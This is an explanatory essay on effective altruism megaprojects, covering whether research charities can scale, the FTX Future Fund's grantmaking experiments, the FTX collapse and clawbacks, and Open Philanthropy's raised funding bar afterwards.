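In *Most research/advocacy charities are not scalable*, Kirsten argued that office work could rarely absorb so much money. Suppose a charity spends half its budget on staff, as GiveWell did, and each employee costs $200,000 a year including benefits and taxes. To spend $100 million a year, it would need 250 employees. Charities that deliver something physical can spend far more per employee, as the Against Malaria Foundation does on bednets. Kirsten concluded that people who wanted to run megaprojects should learn to negotiate contracts and manage supply chains, perhaps in industry or government. But 8 of the 13 charities that the incubator Charity Entrepreneurship had started by then did only research or advocacy.

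| Organisation | Main activity | Annual spending ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell (2020, excluding grants) | Charity research | 6 |
| Against Malaria Foundation (2020) | Bednets | 65 |
| Brookings Institution | Policy research | Over 90 |
| GiveDirectly (2020, transfers only) | Cash transfers | 211 |
| RAND Corporation | Policy research | About 340 |
| RTI International | Contract research | Nearly 1,000 |

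Linch Zhang, a researcher who commented on the post, thought the strong form of this argument was plainly wrong. He pointed out that nineteen US universities each spent more than $1 billion a year on research, and that large research organisations such as RTI existed outside universities too. He considered the more sophisticated objection that much of the work in such places has little value, but did not accept it, because large institutions have produced a good deal of scientific progress. He thought Open Philanthropy and Rethink Priorities had a decent chance of passing $100 million a year without much loss of quality, though he said it might take many years and might not be worth doing. Kirsten accepted that RTI and the Gates Foundation were good counterexamples.

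Another commenter replied that universities can hire any qualified academic, whereas EA organisations often want people with a detailed understanding of EA thinking, which few people have. A third person thought this would only slow the growth of EA research, because as a field matures, researchers break its questions into better-defined pieces that outsiders can work on. They said this had already happened at GiveWell. The second commenter answered that the debate was about megaprojects in the near future, so the speed of growth mattered.

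Kirsten's sum implies spending of $400,000 per employee. At that rate, the eight $100 million organisations needed to use up Todd's surplus would need 2,000 employees if they were all desk-based, equivalent to about three-quarters of the movement's strongly committed members. The entire biosecurity field, with 160 full-time workers, would spend $64 million a year. Organisations could grow beyond these limits by hiring outsiders or buying equipment, but they would have to drop the requirement that most of their staff share the movement's outlook.

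### The record of large projects

Even a project with enough staff may cost more and achieve less than its founders expect, which is why the researcher Ozzie Gooen, one of Young's readers, had advised starting small. The best-known evidence is Flyvbjerg's database of more than 16,000 projects. The Economist's *Why do big projects go wrong* (2023) reports that only 8.5% of them met their original estimates for both cost and time, and only 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits.

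These figures cover projects of many sizes, so by themselves they do not show that bigger projects do worse. In Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023), Flyvbjerg's co-author says that a little under half of all projects come in on budget. According to Flyvbjerg, only about one in ten megaprojects does. Size may not explain all of this large gap, since the two groups probably contain different kinds of projects.

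Someone replied to Gooen that this research was mostly about dams and bridges, which have little in common with what Todd wanted. But Flyvbjerg also found that large computing projects were even riskier than construction, with one in six going over budget by an average of 200%. Gooen thought large projects usually failed because they involved many parties and couldn't be developed in small steps, and that many of the forum's ideas had the same weaknesses. Bridge builders can also draw on long experience. The person proposing shelters agreed that the warning applied to shelters, because much of the money would go on difficult and unfamiliar construction.

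Flyvbjerg's averages for railways suggest how much such errors could matter to a donor. Costs were 44.7% above forecast and passenger numbers 51.4% below, so each passenger cost about three times as much as planned. If Beta, Wildeford's imaginary $100 million project, missed its forecasts by the same percentages, its cost would rise from $500 to nearly $1,500 per unit of impact. That would still meet the lowest bar worked out from Todd's guesses, $2,000 a unit, but not the July 2022 bar of $1,333.

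A reader of the December list thought megaprojects were still worth exploring if a reasonable number succeeded, and gave the Manhattan Project, the French TGV railway and several famous universities as examples. Because these are all successes, they don't show how often such projects succeed. But a funder who expects most grants to fail may accept a low chance of success if the reward is large enough.

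Gooen worried about giving $100 million at once to a team with no experience of similar work, which would have to spend it quickly on plans it could not easily change. He did not object to spending $100 million a year on something that had earned it, and he thought most of the forum's examples, including nuclear grants and Anthropic's research, could grow gradually.

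## The Future Fund's test and the collapse of FTX

In February 2022 a new funder, the FTX Future Fund (2022), announced that it would distribute at least $100 million that year to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and that it could in principle distribute $1 billion. It wanted projects that could start small and grow very large. Sam Bankman-Fried supplied most of the money, and his colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh made large contributions. Nick Beckstead, formerly of Open Philanthropy, ran the fund with Leopold Aschenbrenner, William MacAskill and Ketan Ramakrishnan. Todd put the movement's spending at about $400 million a year, so even the minimum would have raised it by a quarter.

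### Aims and methods

The team was particularly keen on "massively scalable projects", which could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year productively. The bottom of that range is well below Todd's threshold for a megaproject, but the idea is the same. Applicants had to estimate how many dollars a year their project could use "at maximum scale down the road". One applicant asked whether this meant revenue, grants or the dollar value of the project's benefits to society.

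The Future Fund's main goal for 2022 was to learn which ways of giving money away would still work on a much larger scale. The first it tested was an open call, which ran for three weeks from 28 February. Anyone could apply, and the team aimed to decide on most proposals within 14 days.

The second was regranting, in which a funder gives independent people budgets to make grants on its behalf. The FTX Future Fund (2022) started with 21 regrantors, on the theory that large funders often don't know about the best opportunities. By April it had more than 100, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars, and had set aside over $100 million for a six-month trial. Regrantors chose the projects, and the fund's staff checked them mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors based on the amount and quality of their grants.

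The FTX Future Fund (2022) also ran a competition for project ideas, with a one-week deadline. It offered $5,000 for any idea it liked enough to add to its website, and more for exceptional ones. Finally, the fund wanted to recruit founders for its own project ideas, and said this might become its main focus for the year.

### What the fund paid for

The FTX Future Fund (2022) reported that it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million by mid-June. The averages below come from its rounded totals.

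| Method | Grants and investments | Total ($ million) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | 31 | $185,000 |
| Open call | 69 | 27 | $390,000 |
| Chosen by staff | 25 | 73 | $2.9 million |
| **All** | **262** | **132** | **$500,000** |

Nearly half the grants were for less than $50,000, many of them to individuals changing careers or learning a new field. The 41 grants of $500,000 or more made up $109 million of the total. The largest was $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which would pass the money on to others. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports student groups, got about $14 million, and the fund invested $10 million in a company developing a Covid vaccine meant to work against all variants.

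No Future Fund grantee came anywhere near $100 million a year. FTX money did reach that scale in an investment separate from the fund's grants. Sempere notes in *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding* that Bankman-Fried and other FTX employees led a $580 million funding round for Anthropic.

The open call drew more than 1,700 applications, and the fund accepted 4% of them. Some applicants asked for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The team had wanted projects that started no larger than necessary and grew once they showed signs of working. It rated this part of the experiment "worse than expected". Its one clear example of a massively scalable project was the Atlas Fellowship, which gave scholarships to talented high-school students and had received $5 million.

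The team had also hoped to attract technology founders who sympathised with longtermism but had no ties to the movement. Few applied, and most of the promising proposals came from people already in EA or working on the fund's causes. One commenter thought three weeks was too short for someone with a full-time job to develop a fundable plan. Another, who followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter, had not heard of the fund until mid-April, after the call had closed. The low number of applications from such founders is therefore fairly weak evidence that they did not exist.

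The competition was a better test of whether good ideas had gone unnoticed, since an entry needed only a paragraph. It drew close to 1,000 entries. The FTX Future Fund awarded $50,000 in total: $5,000 to each of six winners, $5,000 to the writer of a long list of projects, and $1,000 to each of 15 honourable mentions. It found no entry worth more than the standard prize, and most of the ideas it liked were already familiar. The winners included a translation service for EA writing and an organisation to supply data for AI alignment research. A global campaign against lead poisoning, which its proposer compared to Michael Bloomberg's $1 billion campaign against tobacco, received only an honourable mention.

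The team was most pleased with regranting. Most of the grants went to projects the team would not otherwise have known about, and regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call. One reader asked whether that comparison counted the regrantors' time. If it did not, some of the work had only shifted from staff to regrantors. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June.

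The fund had passed its $100 million minimum in under four months without finding a megaproject. This counts against the view that only very large projects could use up the movement's money. But to reach $1 billion at the same average grant size, it would have had to make about 2,000 grants in a year. It also did not yet know how much good the money was doing. It planned a thorough estimate of cost-effectiveness for the second half of the year, along with prizes and the recruitment of founders. Launching its own start-ups seemed the method best suited to creating megaprojects, but by June the fund had only begun planning and hiring for one.

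### Worries about free spending

The new money made some people uneasy. In March 2022, Young, whose question had started the forum's search for megaprojects, wrote *I feel anxious that there is all this money around*. He had lived on about $12,000 a year for several years after university, and found it surreal that he could now consider applying for five times as much.

In April a widely read forum post raised two worries about the spending, although its author thought most of it was probably worthwhile. The first was that it seemed wasteful and self-serving to outsiders and to some committed members. Student groups were paying for weekly restaurant dinners and weekend retreats, and conference organisers were paying for transatlantic flights. The second was that the money could distort people's judgement. A student who could get free travel and a paid role by promoting longtermism had little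 reason to look hard for flaws in it. The author had met organisers who weren't convinced by longtermism but went along with it for the money, and had heard people talk, perhaps jokingly, about pretending to be effective altruists to get a free trip.

Some readers thought frugality had done damage too. One had been put off early on by the movement's reluctance to spend money even when it was cost-effective, and took this as a sign that people cared more about seeming altruistic than about results. Another, who did hiring, said candidates asked why the salary was so low for such important work more often than they asked why it was so high. But a third pointed out that living cheaply had been a hard signal to fake, and that the movement would need a new one.

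MacAskill replied later that spring, writing in a personal capacity. He recalled the movement's first office, a badly lit basement where lunch was cheap baguettes and hummus, and argued that what made sense then no longer did. He called for "judicious ambition". He accepted that extravagance could repel people and that easy money could keep mediocre projects alive, but he thought the movement was more likely to fail by being too timid, because people are criticised far more often for what they do than for organisations they never founded.

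He illustrated it with 100 grants of $100,000, of which 99 achieve nothing. The other leads to a project that can absorb $100 million and does 20% more good per dollar than the last grant a funder would make. The funder has spent $10 million to gain the equivalent of $20 million. If only one grant in 200 succeeded, the funder would just break even. The gain also depends on the funder still having $100 million when the project is ready for it.

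MacAskill wrote that the total amount of money could fall a lot, especially if FTX crashed, but he expected it to grow because several other wealthy people were sympathetic to the movement. He presented regranting as a partial answer to the worry that everyone would believe whatever pleased a few funders. Regranting spread decisions among more than 100 people, but they were all giving away money from the same source.

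Others were more worried about that source. One forum user described a scenario in which people started new projects that relied on crypto wealth, then the market crashed and the funding disappeared. Another commenter, replying to MacAskill's post, feared that so much money would attract people who were willing to deceive, and that the movement might be surprised by how little of the "pledged" money was ever available. Staff at several universities commented on the fund's launch announcement to ask for basic details about its parent, the FTX Foundation. One of them, at the University of California, Irvine, had been unable to confirm the foundation's tax-exempt status.

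### The mood before November

Enthusiasm for megaprojects was fading several months before FTX failed. Cryptocurrencies and technology shares fell sharply in the first half of 2022. By the summer, shares in Coinbase, a rival exchange, had lost about 62% of their value since January, when FTX last raised money. FTX's official valuation had not changed because it hadn't sold any new shares since then. Open Philanthropy's assets had also shrunk.

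The EA Forum lists 19 posts under its megaprojects tag from August 2021 to September 2022. Five are from June 2022, and only one is from the next four months. This is weak evidence that interest fell, because users choose which posts to tag, but the Future Fund seems to have slowed down as well. As of June, it had made $132 million of grants and expected to make another $25 million soon. Sempere, citing Forbes, puts the FTX Foundation's giving by September at $160 million. If the two figures are comparable, the fund added almost nothing over the summer beyond what it had already planned.

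One commenter on Todd's July post against the phrase "funding overhang" felt that 80,000 Hours repeatedly pushed the community in one direction and later warned that people had gone too far, without acknowledging its own part in the problem. Todd replied that he had said in the post that he used to use the term.

Even so, the people running the Future Fund planned to expand. They had hired one new colleague and made an offer to another, and thought the regranting programme should probably continue in some form after its trial.

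### November 2022

In early November FTX could not repay its customers. The Future Fund's whole team resigned on 10 November in an open letter, which a journalist posted on Twitter, according to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022). Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind the fund. They expected that the fund would be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

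The comments under the letter soon turned to what people had known about Bankman-Fried. Several staff had left Alameda Research, his trading firm, after a bitter split in 2018. One of them recalled telling a handful of people at the time that Bankman-Fried belonged in jail, but thought they had probably taken it as an exaggeration. A commenter whose organisation had accepted a Future Fund grant said many people had warned him that Bankman-Fried was dishonest, though none of them expected large-scale fraud. Another commenter had asked around in 2021 and heard only that the split was painful. The Future Fund had careful procedures for screening grantees, but the movement had no comparable way to pass on warnings about a donor.

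Some grantees had hired people or made plans expecting money that would now never arrive. Others had received their grants but might have to give them back through a clawback, in which the managers of a bankrupt company try to recover money it gave away before it failed, so that they can repay its creditors. Some grantees also felt they should return the money even if no court required it, because it might have belonged to FTX's customers.

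Open Philanthropy invited applications from both groups if they worked on AI risk, biosecurity or building the longtermist community. It promised to consider the value of stability but otherwise to judge applications by its usual standard, and warned that a sizeable fraction might not meet it. Readers asked whether it would guarantee grantees against clawbacks, which might cost less than replacing their grants. One reader objected that a guarantee would make lawsuits more likely, because creditors are more willing to sue someone who can pay. Open Philanthropy said it did not expect to offer a guarantee.

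The claims against Effective Ventures, the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, took more than a year to settle. In late 2023, Effective Ventures' *EV updates* announced that its British and American charities had paid the bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. By then a jury had convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and a law firm hired by Effective Ventures had found no evidence that anyone there knew of it. Effective Ventures also decided to turn its projects into separate organisations, partly because the crisis had shown the drawbacks of keeping them together.

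### A higher bar

With the Future Fund gone, many of its grantees turned to Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, wrote in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that the organisation had no money in FTX but would have to raise its bar for funding, because it had more projects to choose from and its own capital had fallen. It paused most new longtermist commitments for about a month while it worked out how much to raise the bar. It would still honour existing commitments, and expected to spend billions of dollars on longtermist work over the coming decades.

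Some readers thought it should spend more for a year or so to keep good projects alive. One suggested asking the Future Fund's former team which of their grants they were most enthusiastic about and funding those. Another replied that a project did not deserve support just because FTX had once funded it, and that giving people three months of funding to help them move on might be better for the world than keeping weak projects going.

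To set its new funding bar, Open Philanthropy ranked nearly all the longtermist grants it had made in the previous 18 months in tiers. It also included some grants by FTX-related funders. It then worked out how much it could afford. With a 5% return on investments, a funder can spend about 8% of its starting capital each year for 20 years, or about 5.5% for 50 years. On this basis, Open Philanthropy decided to fund everything in the top four tiers, and the fifth under certain conditions. By value, 40% of its own recent longtermist grants fell in the top four tiers and 70% in the top five. Karnofsky suggested 55% as a fair single estimate of the share that would still qualify.

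This was a practical answer to the question of where the longtermist bar lies, which commenters in 2021 and 2022 had been unable to answer. Karnofsky agreed that the ideal method would be to estimate how much each dollar reduces the risk of catastrophe. But he had seen several attempts, and none had produced advice he trusted enough to follow. Open Philanthropy therefore based the bar on its budget.

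The ranking also touched on the dispute over scale. At first Karnofsky ranked a large grant with very high impact per dollar above a tiny one with slightly more, because the money saved by choosing the tiny grant would probably go to something much worse. After talking to a colleague, he decided that impact per dollar alone was the better measure. Some large grants were also split into parts, since the first $1 million given to a project often does more good than the second. A founder planning to spend $100 million would have to justify the last million as well as the first.

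### Large projects after FTX

The collapse removed most of the surplus that had prompted the call for megaprojects. One estimate that November put the community's wealth about 55% below its July 2021 level, which would be roughly $21 billion on Todd's figures. Spending 2% of that each year would provide about $415 million. After the $225 million wage bill in Todd's example, $190 million would remain, enough for about two $100 million-a-year projects, compared with nearly eight in his original calculation.

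Some people kept working on large projects. In December 2022, the longtermism team at Rethink Priorities published an account of its year, whose title included "updates in light of the current situation". The EA Forum's tag also has a series on "scalable longtermist projects" from February 2023, a list of lesser-known megaproject ideas from that April, and research on large-scale global health programmes from May. The next post, from April 2025, has "$100 million dollar grant funding opportunity for EA" in its title. It drew one comment, compared with 173 on Young's question in 2021.

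Funding recovered faster than interest in megaprojects. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, reported that the organisation gave more than $750 million in 2023, nearly twice what it gave in 2021 and well above Todd's 2021 estimate for the entire movement. By then it had about 110 staff and five new programme areas.

That growth left the movement relying heavily on Moskovitz and Tuna. In 2024 their foundation, Good Ventures, withdrew from several smaller causes that made up less than 5% of its annual giving. Open Philanthropy said the foundation planned to keep increasing its grants in the areas it already supported, but by default would not enter new ones in the near term. Anyone proposing a megaproject in a new field would probably need another donor.
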